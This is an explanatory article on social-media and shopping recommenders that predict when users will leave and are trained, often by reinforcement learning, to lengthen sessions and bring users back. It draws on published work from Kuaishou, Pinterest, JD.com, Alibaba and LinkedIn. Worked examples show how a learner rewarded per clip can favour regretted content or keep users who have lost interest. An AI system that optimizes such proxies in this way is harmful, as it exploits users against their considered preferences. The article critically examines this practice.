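# Recommender systems that detect disengagement and act to keep users

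## How a recommender can notice that a user is about to leave

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person from a stock too large to look through. Shops use recommenders to suggest products, and streaming services use them to suggest films. On social media, a recommender fills the feed, the scrolling column of posts or short videos that people see when they open the app. The feed has no end, so the recommender keeps picking items until the person leaves. A company that sells advertising between the posts therefore earns more the longer people stay.

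Companies therefore have a reason to predict departures and act on them. Some have trained their feeds to do this with reinforcement learning (RL), a method of training by trial and reward that takes into account an action's later results as well as its immediate ones. A retention intervention is an action that such a system chooses because it makes a user less likely to leave or more likely to come back. It can help the user, since a person bored by a run of dull clips may be glad when the feed improves, but it can also keep someone awake who had meant to go to bed. The feed's records can look the same in both cases.

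### What a feed records

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the feed works at LinkedIn, a professional network with 1.2 billion members. Software first gathers candidate posts from several sources. A ranking model then estimates how likely the member is to take each of several actions on each post, such as liking it, commenting on it, or staying on it beyond a set time. The system weights these estimates, combines them into one score per post, sorts the posts by score and applies some business rules. A typical request involves about 500 candidates. To score them, the model reads up to 1,000 entries from the member's history, each containing a post and what the member did in response, and the whole computation must finish within a few hundred milliseconds. TikTok describes a similar process for its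 own feed, in which signals from the user go into a prediction score for each video and the videos with the highest scores appear.

These systems measure what is usually called engagement, which covers clicks, watch time, likes, session length and return visits. Engagement measures use, and engineers have to infer whether that use did the person any good. Each of these quantities is therefore a proxy, something measurable that engineers optimize in place of what they want.

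For a long time, the main proxy for engagement was the click. But users click before they see the content, so a misleading headline can get as many clicks as an honest one. In 2014, Xing Yi and colleagues at Yahoo proposed in *Beyond Clicks* to use dwell time, the time a user spends on an item after opening it, instead. They had to adjust it for the device and the type of content, because people spend longer on some types than others regardless of what they think of them. They used the adjusted figure to train Yahoo's recommendations.

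For video, dwell time is watch time, and apps that start the next clip automatically may have no click to record. *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, points out that TikTok's feed starts drawing inferences about a new user from implicit signals such as how long they watch particular videos, while other networks first ask whom the user wants to follow. Engineers usually convert watch time into labels. On Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, a "long view" lasts more than about 18 seconds or reaches the end of the video, according to *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026). *Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (2025), which reports tests on the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, treats a quick skip as negative feedback and tries cut-offs of two, four and six seconds.

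Not everyone welcomed the use of time as a signal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, an analysis of the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, found that the code apparently did not predict whether a user would pause on a tweet while scrolling. It approved of the omission, arguing that ranking by such pauses promotes things that people "can't help rubbernecking" even if they would never share them. Twitter, now X, has since published newer code. According to a developer's analysis reported by PiunikaWeb (2026), the newer system scores posts partly on how long the user will spend reading them.

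### What lingering can mean

The pause over a tweet is an example of lingering time, which is how long a user stays on an item or screen without acting. Unlike dwell time, it doesn't require the user to have opened anything, though engineers often call both "dwell". Measuring it takes some guesswork because several posts may be visible at once. *Understanding Short-term Changes in Online Activity Sessions* (Kooti, Subbian and colleagues, 2017), a study of Facebook, divided the seconds among the visible stories by the share of the screen each one filled. A story that filled half the screen for ten seconds was credited with five seconds.

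A user may linger on an item out of interest or hesitation. A hesitant shopper, for example, may look at a product for some time without much wanting it. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) is about this kind of behavior. The user's attention may also have begun to fade, so that the item stays on the screen because they have stopped scrolling.

Short stays are also hard to interpret. *OmniSimulator* (2026) uses small language models to imitate app users. In one example, a user who had earlier watched at length now leaves many videos after one to three seconds. The model labels this as fatigue and predicts that the user will watch the next video for about six seconds. This is plausible, but nobody measured the user's tiredness. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (2020) found that many readers of a news app had short dwell times but kept using it,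 which suggests that some people read fast or skim. Reading time also varies with age, and on Facebook the gap per story between people in their late fifties and those aged 15 to 20 was as large as 80 percent.

The time a user spends on each of a series of posts is more informative than the time spent on any one of them. Kooti and colleagues studied a sample of millions of Facebook users in June 2015, all of whom had set their feeds to show the newest posts first. An ordinary feed puts the most promising posts at the top, where people would spend longer anyway, so this choice kept the ranking algorithm from confounding the results. The study split each person's activity into sessions and, because some people leave a page open all day, counted a new session whenever more than ten minutes had passed without any interaction. Among sessions of equal length, people spent less and less time on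 each post as the session went on, and the time dropped steeply at the end.

The steep drop would be a useful signal for detecting departures, but it may be peculiar to chronological feeds. The paper's tentative explanation is that people had reached stories they already knew, scrolled on a little to make sure, and left. The other result probably generalizes better. A classifier used the first minute of a session and the user's past habits to predict whether the session would be short (up to 5 minutes), medium (up to 15) or long. It was right 48.3 percent of the time, against 37.0 percent for a rule that always guessed the user's most common class. The most informative feature was the average time per story in that first minute, and people who scrolled quickly from the start tended to leave soon. An improvement of eleven points is modest for predicting a single session, but it could still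 be useful to a company that makes such predictions across an enormous number of sessions and can revise each one after every item.

LinkedIn's engineers found a related pattern that caused a problem in training their model. If a member stayed on the first post of a session for more than 15 seconds, they were also more likely to stay that long on later posts in that session than on posts outside it. During training, the model could exploit this by using what the member had done a moment earlier in the same visit, information that is not yet available when the live system ranks the posts. Hertel and colleagues removed the problem by shuffling the order of posts within each session. The correlation suggests that how long people stay depends partly on a condition that lasts through the visit, perhaps mood or free time, as well as on the post.

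A model can predict the exit probability, which is the estimated chance that the user leaves after the current item. Some exits have little to do with the choice of content. *Towards User-level QoE* (2025), a study of video streaming, estimated the chance of leaving at each segment of a video and found that stalls, which are interruptions while the video loads, affected it on the order of a tenth, compared with a hundredth for smoothness and a thousandth for picture quality. A recommender that ignored stalls would treat exits caused by the network as evidence that the user disliked the video.

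Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Cumulative User Engagement in Sequential Recommendation*, built an exit model for a large shopping platform at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group. The platform's logs record the last batch of items a user saw, but not which item in it put the user off. The researchers therefore assumed that the user disliked everything in the last batch, and that every earlier batch contained at least one item good enough to keep the user browsing. They then used multi-instance learning, which trains on labels for whole batches, to produce an exit estimate for each item. In tests the model had an AUC of 0.84, meaning that, given one batch that ended a session and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 84 percent of the time. Their click model scored 0.72, though on a different task.

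### A feed as a reinforcement learning problem

A prediction that a user is about to leave affects the feed only if the recommender uses it to choose what to show. Reinforcement learning (RL) connects the prediction to that choice. Its terms fit a feed fairly directly, with the recommender as the learner and the user as the environment in which it acts.

The state is the information the system has about the user when it chooses what to show next, and that choice is the action. In *PrefRec* (2022), the state includes fixed facts, such as age and gender, and changing ones, such as how often the user has recently liked posts. A system built to detect when users are about to leave might add the last few watch times and the length of the session so far. After each action, the system receives a reward, which is a number computed from the user's response. In *RecoMind* (2025), the possible responses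 include saving an item, hiding it and leaving the app, which ends the session. The policy is the learned rule for picking an action in each state.

There remains the time horizon, or how far ahead rewards count. Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Search, Recommendation, and Online Advertising*, give the standard formula, in which the learner maximizes the expected value of

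r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma, the discount factor) a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, and engineers call such a policy greedy. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps after the next one still has about a third of the next one's weight. Most older recommenders were greedy. RL lets a recommender prefer an item that brings little reward at once but leads to more later.

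A recommender can also take into account what happens after a session ends. *ResAct* (2022) describes an ideal recommender as one that increases the number of items users consume in a session and shortens the time until their next session. Retention refers to whether and how soon a user comes back. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Xia and colleagues (2019) also train for results that arrive only after a delay. Increasing consumption within a session may not bring users back sooner. Kooti and colleagues found that people who had stayed on Facebook longer tended to take longer to return.

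### A worked example

The simplest model of a session gives the user the same chance of leaving after every item. If that chance is 0.05, the average session lasts 1/0.05 = 20 items. *SOBA* (2020) uses a model of this type and assumes that recommendations have no effect on session length, so a recommender cannot prevent departures in this model. A model can let recommendations affect departures by putting each user in one of two states, engaged or fading, and making movement between the states depend on what the user sees. An earlier version of this idea appears in *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning* (2018), where a user can tire of one kind of recommendation and regain interest after a rest from it.

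Each clip watched earns a reward of 1. The numbers below are invented. "Engaged" means only that the user is unlikely to leave, whether or not they enjoy the clips.

| State and clip shown | Leaves | Fading next | Engaged next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged, ordinary clip | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Fading, ordinary clip | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Fading, intervention clip | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Take first a feed that shows only ordinary clips. Write E for the expected number of clips that a user will still watch when engaged, and F for the number when fading. The user watches one clip now, and what comes after depends on the state that follows:

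E = 1 + 0.80E + 0.15F

F = 1 + 0.10E + 0.50F

Leaving contributes nothing, so its term drops out. The first equation simplifies to E = 5 + 0.75F and the second to F = 2 + 0.2E. Substituting the second into the first gives E = 6.5 + 0.15E, so E is about 7.6 and F is about 3.5, which means a fading user is worth less than half as much to this feed as an engaged one.

If the feed instead shows the intervention clip whenever the user is fading, the first equation stays the same. The second becomes F = 1 + 0.40E + 0.50F, which simplifies to F = 2 + 0.8E, and the solution is E = 16.25 and F = 15. Sessions that start with an engaged user become more than twice as long on average, although intervention clips make up less than a quarter of them (3.75 of 16.25 clips).

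A greedy learner ranks the intervention and the ordinary clip equally, because the fading user watches one clip either way and each earns 1. A learner that looks one clip further ahead ranks the intervention higher. The user stays for the second clip with probability 0.90 after the intervention and 0.60 after the ordinary clip, so the expected totals are 1.9 and 1.6.

A longer horizon matters more when the intervention reduces the reward at first. Suppose users tend to watch only part of the intervention clip, so that it earns 0.6 instead of 1. Over two clips, the ordinary choice then earns more, 1.6 against 1.5. Over three clips, the intervention earns more, about 2.2 against 2.0, and over the whole session F is 13 with the intervention and 3.5 without it. A learner could therefore reject or adopt this intervention on the same data, depending on its horizon.

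The learner can build the table itself by trying both clips on many users and counting the outcomes. It can also learn without a "fading" label, as long as the state contains something that goes along with fading, such as a run of quick skips.

Zhao and colleagues built a recommender that accounts for the chance that a user will leave. In their model, each position in the browsing sequence is a state, leaving is a permanent state, and every item has an estimated click probability and an estimated exit probability. The planner works backwards from the last position. It calculates the value of showing an item as the item's click probability plus the product of the probability that the user stays and the value of the next position. At each position, it picks the item with the highest value. They compared this system with a greedy one that ranked items by click probability alone.

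The two systems differ only if the items that attract clicks are not the same as the items that keep people browsing, and on this platform the overlap was weak. When the team listed the 20 items most likely to earn a click from each user and the 20 least likely to end the session, items on both lists made up about a third of all the items listed. In calculations on past sessions, planning 20 items ahead produced 2.3 times as many clicks as the greedy system and about three times the browsing length, while the click rate per item fell from 0.37 to 0.29. Those calculations assumed that the model's own probabilities were correct, which biases the results in the planner's favor. In a one-week live test, the planner increased clicks by about 7.6 percent and browsing length by about 5.9 percent. Because clicks rose slightly more than browsing length, these shoppers apparently did not click on a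 smaller share of what they saw. Still, as in the example, the exit estimates made it worthwhile to choose items for their effect on leaving.

### Two clips with the same reward

For the fading user described earlier, two intervention clips could have the same probabilities, 0.10 for leaving and 0.40 for recovery, even if the user is glad to have seen one and regrets the other, such as an ugly quarrel that was hard to look away from. The clips differ in the user's reflective preference, which is what the user wants on consideration, as opposed to what the user does in the moment. The equations don't include this preference, so E is 16.25 and F is 15 with either clip. If the feed uses the second clip, an average session contains 3.75 clips that the user would rather not have watched, and each of them adds 1 to the total.

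More training or data would not fix this, because the learner is not mistaken about the reward. The two values are equal, so more data brings its estimates of them closer together.

When clips tie, the learner chooses between them by chance. But suppose the regretted clip keeps users slightly better, with a 0.08 chance of leaving and a 0.42 chance of recovery. Then E rises to about 17.6 and F to about 16.8, and a learner with a long horizon will settle on the regretted clip for every fading user. Nothing within the session counts against that clip, but the user's regret might show up later in fewer return visits or a deleted app, and a horizon that reached that far could capture some of it.

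A clip could instead make stopping harder without reviving a fading user's interest. The chance of recovery stays at 0.10, as with an ordinary clip, but the chance of leaving falls to 0.05, so the user stays fading with probability 0.85. The user now leaves with probability 0.05 in both states, so the average session is 20 clips long, as in the one-state model. That is longer than the 16.25 clips when the feed restored people's interest. On average the user spends ten of the 20 clips fading, compared with 3.75 with the reviving clip. A learner rewarded per clip can therefore do better by holding on to people who have lost interest than by interesting them again.

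Rewards this crude are common in research but less so in large commercial feeds, which combine many signals. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated a recommender that received +1 for each suggestion a user accepted and −1 for each one refused, with no term for addiction. Their simulated users acted partly from habit and partly from planning. Users for whom most content was addictive mostly came to choose short-term rewards too often, while those for whom most content was not addictive gradually left the platform. The researchers built the vulnerability into their users, so we can't infer from the result how many real people share it.

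The same holds for the feed in the example. Its designers might only have wanted it to show clips that people watch. They might then have tested the new version, found that sessions were longer, and taken this as a sign that users liked it. Whether the outcome counts as manipulation depends on whether manipulation requires intent. To train the learner to favor the clip that users are glad they watched, someone would have to add a measure of regret to the reward, and a log of watched clips does not contain one.

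## Feeds trained to lengthen sessions and bring users back

Engineers at several large platforms have published papers on recommenders that learn from when users leave and when they return. Most of these papers report live tests, and some of the systems now help choose what hundreds of millions of people see. The systems differ in how they handle disengagement, the run-up to leaving a session or giving up a service. Some explicitly estimate how likely the user is to leave. Others make no such estimate but are rewarded when users stay longer or come back sooner, so they can learn to respond to signs of disengagement that nobody has defined. A few do neither but still affect how long people stay.

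### FeedRec and its simulated shopper

FeedRec, which Zou and colleagues developed in 2019 with data from the Chinese online retailer JD.com, was an early attempt to include users' return visits in the reward. The reward combines clicks with two delayed measures. One is browsing depth, which adds to the reward whenever the user looks at an item and scrolls on. The other is the reciprocal of the time between visits, so a return after one day adds twice as much as a return after two.

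One of the system's two neural networks, the Q-network, estimates the total future reward from showing each possible next item. Its input is the session so far, including what the user did with each item and how long they stayed on it. Skips far outnumber purchases, so the network tracks the main kinds of action separately to ensure that the rare ones still affect its estimates.

The S-network simulates the user. Given a session and a proposed item, it predicts the user's response, the dwell time, the number of days until the next visit, and whether the user leaves. The researchers needed it because an untrained recommender would annoy real shoppers, while training on old logs alone tends to become unstable. Two standard RL methods they trained only on logs peaked after about 40 rounds and then quickly got worse, whereas FeedRec's Q-network trained on both simulated and logged sessions and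 stayed stable. Only the S-network explicitly predicts leaving. The Q-network, which picks the items, learns about leaving through the reward.

The researchers tested FeedRec on 1,000 artificial users whose chance of staying depended on how varied the recommendations were. In one version of the test, more variety always made users more likely to stay, while in the other a moderate amount worked best. FeedRec learned the right level in both, although its reward contained no term for variety.

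To evaluate FeedRec on data from real shoppers, the team used 17 days of logs from July 2018, covering about 472,000 users. They trained on the first 15 days and estimated results on the last two, giving more weight to logged sessions that resembled the new policy's choices. They estimated that FeedRec's users would browse 25.6 items per session and return after 3.9 days, while the best figures for any competing method were 18.1 items and 5.7 days. A version rewarded only for quick returns also got more estimated clicks per session than one rewarded only for clicks (3.7 against 2.6). These gains are very large, and the paper reports no live test to confirm them. Such estimates become unreliable when the new policy differs a lot from the one that produced the logs.

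### Kuaishou's reward for coming back

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes RLUR, an algorithm that Kuaishou has fully launched in its app.

A session starts when the user opens the app. Each request the app sends for more videos is one step for the learner. The state includes the user's age, gender and location, statistics on past behavior, and the videos from the last three requests with the user's responses to them.

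Before RLUR acts, eight other models score every candidate video on the responses it is likely to get, such as watch time, short views, long views, likes and comments. RLUR's action is to set a weight between 0 and 4 for each of the eight scores. The feed ranks the videos by their weighted totals, much as LinkedIn's does, and shows the top six. RLUR might, for example, learn to put more weight on long views after a run of quick skips. Choosing eight weights is much easier than choosing directly among millions of videos.

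When the user leaves, the learner has to wait. Once the user opens the app again, it receives the return time, which is the gap between the last request of the old session and the first request of the new one. RLUR tries to minimize

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the gap after the current session, T₂ the gap after the next one, and γ is 0.95. The discount applies once per session. If it applied at every request, a gap that came 50 requests later would keep only about 8 percent of its weight, and the learner would mostly ignore what happens after long sessions.

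Return times differ greatly between users and are noisy, since people also stay away because of exams or holidays. RLUR therefore divides each actual gap by a rough estimate of the expected gap. To produce this estimate, a separate model uses the session to predict the probability that the user returns within a threshold time, which the engineers set so that 60 percent of all gaps are shorter. RLUR then multiplies the threshold by the probability that the user returns after it, which strictly gives a lower bound on the expected gap.

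As an invented example, suppose the threshold is 20 hours. A heavy user with a 75 percent chance of returning sooner has an expected gap of 0.25 × 20 = 5 hours, and an occasional user with a 20 percent chance has an expected gap of 0.8 × 20 = 16 hours. If both return after 10 hours, the heavy user's ratio is 2, which counts as a poor result, and the occasional user's is about 0.6, which counts as a good one. The correction removes only differences that the model can predict. If an unexpected exam delays a user's return, the delay still counts against the feed, but RLUR caps the ratio at 3 to limit the damage. The engineers also trained separate policies for very active and less active users, because the very active users would otherwise dominate the training.

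The delay causes a different problem, because a reward may arrive days after the action that earned it, when the policy has already changed. The engineers give old data less weight the further the policy has moved from the one that produced it. They also added immediate rewards for watch time in seconds and the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, plus a bonus for unfamiliar user histories to encourage exploration. These immediate rewards have the same weight in training as the return time. The paper justifies this on the grounds that they correlate with returning, but it also rewards a video that keeps someone watching even if the video does nothing to bring them back.

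In the live test, Kuaishou randomly assigned users to RLUR or an automated search for good ranking weights. The difference between the groups grew for about 100 days and then leveled off. RLUR's users opened the app 0.45 percent more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2 percent higher. Next-day return rates rose by 0.053 percent and seventh-day return rates by 0.063 percent. The paper gives no group sizes or error margins, though it says that a 0.01 percent change in retention is statistically significant on such platforms. *SaFRO* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) puts Kuaishou's daily users at more than 400 million, and 0.2 percent of that is about 800,000 people.

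RLUR learns about disengagement through its reward, because it uses predicted return times only to help score sessions. It doesn't estimate whether a user is about to leave.

SaFRO applies a related reward to Kuaishou's search function, where people often leave as soon as they find what they wanted. The reward for a search is zero if the user then rephrases the query. Otherwise it is higher the sooner the user searches again, relative to that user's habits, and higher still if they search the next day. Kuaishou tested the system on 10 percent of search traffic for two months. Rephrased queries fell by 0.3 percent, watch time rose by 0.6 percent, and more people searched again the next day. The engineers call this reward "satisfaction", but they inferred it entirely from behavior. Fewer rephrased queries suggest that people found what they wanted. The rest of the reward is harder to interpret,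 because a search that answers someone's question and leaves them no need to search again for a week scores lower than one that leads to another search within the hour. Like RLUR, SaFRO learns from users leaving only through the reward.

### Estimating the chance of leaving at each position

Other systems estimate the exit probability directly. In *On Modeling Long-Term User Engagement from Stochastic Feedback*, Zhang, Yao and Xiao (2023) replace the discount factor γ, a fixed number in the standard formula, with the estimated chance that the user continues. The model learns this chance from logs of where users stopped. Future clicks then count for less after an item that tends to end sessions. In a one-week test on a short-video service, with at least 630,000 users in each group, the number of videos watched rose by 2.7 percent and total viewing time by 1.6 percent. A version with a fixed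 discount factor raised the number of videos watched by 1.6 percent and had no statistically significant effect on viewing time. The number of videos the service showed to each user hardly changed, so the gain seems to have come from people clicking on more of what they saw.

Kuaishou estimates exits at a later stage called re-ranking, when about 120 candidate videos remain. One set of models proposes several lists of six videos, and another model, the evaluator, scores the lists and picks one to show. Earlier evaluators credited a list with the value of all six videos, although many users leave before the end. *From Generation to Consumption* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAVE, an evaluator that accounts for these early exits.

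CAVE estimates the chance that the user stops at each position in the list by averaging two parts, one interest-driven and one random. A neural network computes the interest-driven part from the user's profile and the list up to that position. The random part represents outside causes and depends only on the position. The engineers estimated it by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard statistical model of how long something lasts, to counts of how often users in general stop at each position.

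The names of the two parts overstate how much the method reveals about why users leave. Nobody labeled any exit as a loss of interest, and the network learns whatever probabilities make the predicted value of a list match what users consumed. The paper counts fatigue among the random causes, so the part meant to cover it is the same for rested and exhausted users. Both parts still improve prediction. On a dataset of 100,000 users, CAVE scored 76 percent for ordering each user's lists correctly, compared with 72 percent without the random part and 66 percent without the interest-driven part.

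The evaluator uses these estimates to calculate an expected value for each list. For each position, it multiplies the chance that the user stops there by the total value of the videos watched up to that point, then adds the results. The table shows the calculation for three invented lists, shortened to three videos each. Stopping after the third video also covers users who finish the list and go on to the next one.

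| List | Value if the user stops after video 1, 2 or 3 | Chance of stopping there | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 6 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 2.7 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 3.8 |
| C | 1, 2, 6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 5.1 |

An evaluator that ignored exits would rank A above B, because A is worth more when watched in full. CAVE ranks B above A because B offers its best video first, before half the users have gone. This may be an improvement for someone with little time. But CAVE ranks C highest, even though C is worth exactly as much as A at every position, because C's videos make people less likely to stop early. As with the two clips in the earlier example, the calculation doesn't account for why people stay.

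In a live test of at least two weeks, with tens of millions of users in each group, CAVE raised the average watch time per video by 0.068 percent and a measure of retention over the following week by 0.065 percent. The paper presents these gains as proof of a lasting improvement in user satisfaction, although the test measured only use. Kuaishou then deployed CAVE to all its users.

*SWIM* (Pu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a newer alternative to CAVE, estimates the chance that the user continues after each video and multiplies these chances together, so the probability of reaching the fourth video is the product of the first three chances. The model trains directly on whether users continued and takes into account the user's earlier responses in the session. It doesn't use CAVE's Weibull curve, which has only two adjustable numbers and can't follow a sudden wave of exits, for instance after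 a repeated video. When SWIM replaced CAVE in a test on Kuaishou's main feed, time in the app rose by 0.351 percent and retention over the following week by 0.048 percent.

Both evaluators detect disengagement explicitly, but their horizon is only a few videos. SWIM is trained to predict whether the user will continue to the next list, but the score used to choose the current list doesn't include that prediction. RLUR has a horizon of many sessions and does not estimate exits. Kuaishou has deployed both kinds of system in its app.

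### Pinterest's saved and abandoned Pins

Pinterest is an app where people find and save images of things like recipes, outfits and furniture. Its engineers have tried to identify behavior that precedes long-term use and have built it into ranking models that don't use reinforcement learning.

Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, found that Pinterest users who soon went back to a saved Pin were active on more days in the following month, though the team notes that active people may simply go back sooner. They trained the model that recommends related Pins to predict whether a user would save a Pin and then go back to it. Seeing the Pin again on one's own profile counted only if it happened on the day of the save, while clicking on it there counted for a week. Same-day views equalled about 26 percent of the number of saves, and clicks 9 percent. The final ranking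 gave this prediction 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save.

The live test ran for two months in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group. Clicks on recently saved Pins rose by 1.2 percent, total time in the app by 0.39 percent, and active users by about 0.1 percent. Sessions of at least five minutes became 0.41 percent more common, but the number of people who had such sessions did not change noticeably. The additional long sessions therefore came mostly from people who already had sessions of that length.

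This system predicts only whether people will return to Pins they have saved. It neither detects disengagement nor learns from it. Using this prediction raised saves for topics that people tend to save and revisit, such as beauty and architecture, and lowered them for finance and health. People save health Pins often but seldom open them again. Some may have forgotten the Pin, while others may have learned the exercise it shows and no longer need it, but the model treats both cases the same.

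*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) looks for early signs of lasting use on Pinterest. The team tried to predict which people active on at most one day a week would become regular users. About 4 percent did. People who saved Pins and explored related ones were more likely to become regular users. People who clicked lightly on Pins from many topics were less likely to, after the team adjusted for how many Pins each person saw.

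Pinterest also found that when a user opened a Pin and closed it within a second, the session was more likely to end there, and a save or another useful action was less likely to follow. It trained its ranking model to predict these brief looks and lower the score of Pins likely to cause them. The model thus acts on a predicted warning sign of leaving, though it doesn't calculate the probability of an exit.

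The first version used a one-second threshold for everyone. The home feed's overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were becoming less engaged and returning less. The team found that these users fairly often took useful actions after looking at a Pin for more than about half a second, so the one-second threshold had penalized Pins that interested them. With a half-second threshold for this group, a month-long test showed no such decline. Total time rose by 0.35 percent, and people hid or reported fewer Pins.

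Another change credited a Pin with the saves, downloads and screenshots that users made later in the same session. Total time and weekly users each rose by about 0.1 percent in the version that counted downloads and screenshots. Pinterest ran its home feed tests on 1.5 percent of traffic for three to four weeks. The paper reports relative changes but not the number of users.

Wang and colleagues justify lengthening sessions by arguing that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which in turn lead to faster returns. In their Pinterest data, people came back about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. Kooti and colleagues had found the opposite on Facebook, where longer stays tended to precede longer absences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is observational, and they report no adjustment for how much each person uses the app.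 Heavy users may have both longer sessions and shorter gaps between them, in which case making a session longer would not bring anyone back sooner.

### A small experiment with similar videos

A feed can also lengthen sessions without predicting when users will leave. *WATCHLENS* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents an open-source platform that lets researchers outside video companies run their own video experiments. Kim and Lee demonstrated it with 30 university students, who used a TikTok-like app for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The app had a feed and a watch page, which showed further recommendations next to the current video. Only the watch page's recommendation policy varied. For two days it suggested videos from the same category as the current one, and for the other two it drew them evenly from five categories. Half the students got the similar videos first.

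Students spent a median of 44.8 seconds on each watch page with similar videos and 34.0 seconds with varied ones. Median sessions lasted 25 videos instead of 23, and total watch time per session rose from about 700 to 1,079 seconds. After a video, students went straight to another one from the watch page 72.9 percent of the time with similar videos and 66.3 percent with varied ones. They left the app 2.5 percent of the time with similar videos and 3.0 percent with varied ones, which Kim and Lee describe as comparable. So the policy mainly affected whether students went back to the feed. The small difference in leaving could still matter over a long session, because if the chance of leaving were the same after every video, students would watch an average of 40 videos with similar recommendations and 33 with varied ones.

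The study is small, and the daily minimum makes the exits hard to interpret, because some students may have stayed to complete their 20 minutes. The designers also replaced automatic swiping with clicks, so students had to choose to continue, which most short-video apps don't require. The result also conflicts with FeedRec's, whose policy favored more varied items on the JD.com data. Pinterest's engineers, however, report that clicks and saves fell by more than 1 percent when they deliberately increased variety in the past, so the effect of variety on whether people stay apparently differs between feeds.

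### Why engineers count returns, and what they leave out

Engineers defend these systems by arguing that people return to what they value. Cai and colleagues write that retention "reflects user satisfaction", and Jiang and colleagues make a similar claim about going back to a saved Pin. The argument is sensible, because someone may keep watching when the next video starts by itself, but they have to open the app again to return. A reward based on returns could therefore reflect some of the regret that a reward for watching misses. With Pinterest's failed threshold, for example, return data revealed a problem that the home feed's overall figures had hidden.

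People can also return out of habit, prompted by cues and repetition without much of a decision. Companies supply some of these cues themselves, including notifications. Pinterest extended its new rewards to the system that ranks its notifications, and weekly users rose by 0.11 percent. The company's figures don't distinguish people who returned because of a notification from those who had been looking forward to returning.

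The small percentages in the companies' tests can also mislead. Each test compares a new system with one that engineers had already tuned for engagement, so it measures only the effect of the latest refinement. None of the tests included a group without such tuning, so they cannot show how much of the time people spend in these apps comes from tuning as a whole. The students' watch time in the WatchLens study suggests that the choice of policy can have an effect much larger than a fraction of a percent.

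The papers don't report asking users in the live tests whether they were glad to have stayed or had meant to stop earlier. They also don't report how much of the added use came late at night or from people trying to cut down. Pinterest's counts of hidden and reported Pins come closest to a record of what users did not want, but they cover only objections to particular Pins, and a user can like every Pin in a session and still wish it had been shorter.

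## Users who linger on things they do not want

Someone opens a recommended video, watches for a while hoping it will improve, and decides it was a waste of time. The app records a click and perhaps a minute of viewing, which many ranking models would count in the video's favor. The 2026 version of *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* tries to measure how common this experience is and reports a test of a recommender that takes it into account.

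The study defines hesitation as a state of uncertainty in which the user spends extra effort before deciding whether an item interests them. For example, a shopper might read ten reviews of a kettle before buying it. Tolerance begins with similar curiosity, but the user carries on with the item after realizing that they don't want it, as when a shopper keeps reading about a kettle they have already ruled out.

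### What people reported and what the logs show

The researchers ran two surveys through CSDN, a Chinese website for software developers, and received 6,644 and 3,864 responses. They kept only those from people who were aware of recommender systems in their daily lives, which left 5,556 and 2,879. About 94 percent said they had hesitated over a recommendation, though a single occasion was enough to count. When they spent a long time on something and then found it uninteresting, 59 percent said they felt frustrated or annoyed, or felt they had wasted their time. Seventy percent said they would eventually stop using the platform if this kept happening.

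The study concludes that tolerance directly affects retention, but the surveys can't establish that. They asked people to predict how they would behave in an unpleasant hypothetical situation, and some people who say they would leave may actually stay. The respondents were also more technically minded than the public.

The surveys were more useful for finding behavior that might indicate tolerance. Ninety percent of respondents agreed that someone who clicks on a product but doesn't buy it or add it to the cart isn't truly interested. Eighty-eight percent agreed that people lack real interest in a video if they skim it or speed it up and so watch much less of it than usual.

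The researchers then looked for these signs in existing records from Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, and Kuaishou. They counted a Taobao click as tolerance if the user did not buy the product or add it to the cart or favorites, and a Kuaishou video as tolerance if the user watched a smaller share of it than their average. They compared one week with the next for about 143,500 Taobao users and 26,500 Kuaishou users. People who showed more tolerance in the first week were more likely to click on fewer products, or watch fewer videos, in the second.

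This correlation has other possible explanations. Someone shopping for a sofa may click on dozens, buy one, and have no reason to look at more the following week. On Taobao, the measure of tolerance was a number of clicks, so it would pick out people who had clicked unusually often in the first week. Their clicks would tend to fall back toward normal in the second week even if they had enjoyed everything they clicked on.

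The signs also cover many cases that the definition doesn't. Most window-shopping is clicking without buying, and anyone whose viewing varies will watch some videos for less than their own average. The user may have got what they wanted from the first ten seconds of a video. The records don't show when, or whether, the user realized they had lost interest.

### A test that stopped counting every click as interest

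The researchers ran their experiment on a Chinese video-streaming platform with tens of millions of active users. The platform's ranking model had learned from clicks as positive examples and ignored recommendations as negative ones. The researchers kept a click as a full positive only if the user then watched a larger percentage of the video than that user's average. They labeled clicks followed by less viewing as tolerance examples.

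They tried both moving these examples in with the negatives and keeping them as weak positives. If the model gives a click the probability ŷ, a normal positive example adds −log ŷ to the error that training tries to reduce. A weak positive adds −β log ŷ, where β lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller the further the viewing fell short of the user's average. The model therefore learned less from a user who gave up almost at once than from one who nearly reached their average.

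Each test group had 80,000 users and ran for seven days alongside a control group of similar size. The researchers measured how many users returned the next day and how long people stayed on the platform.

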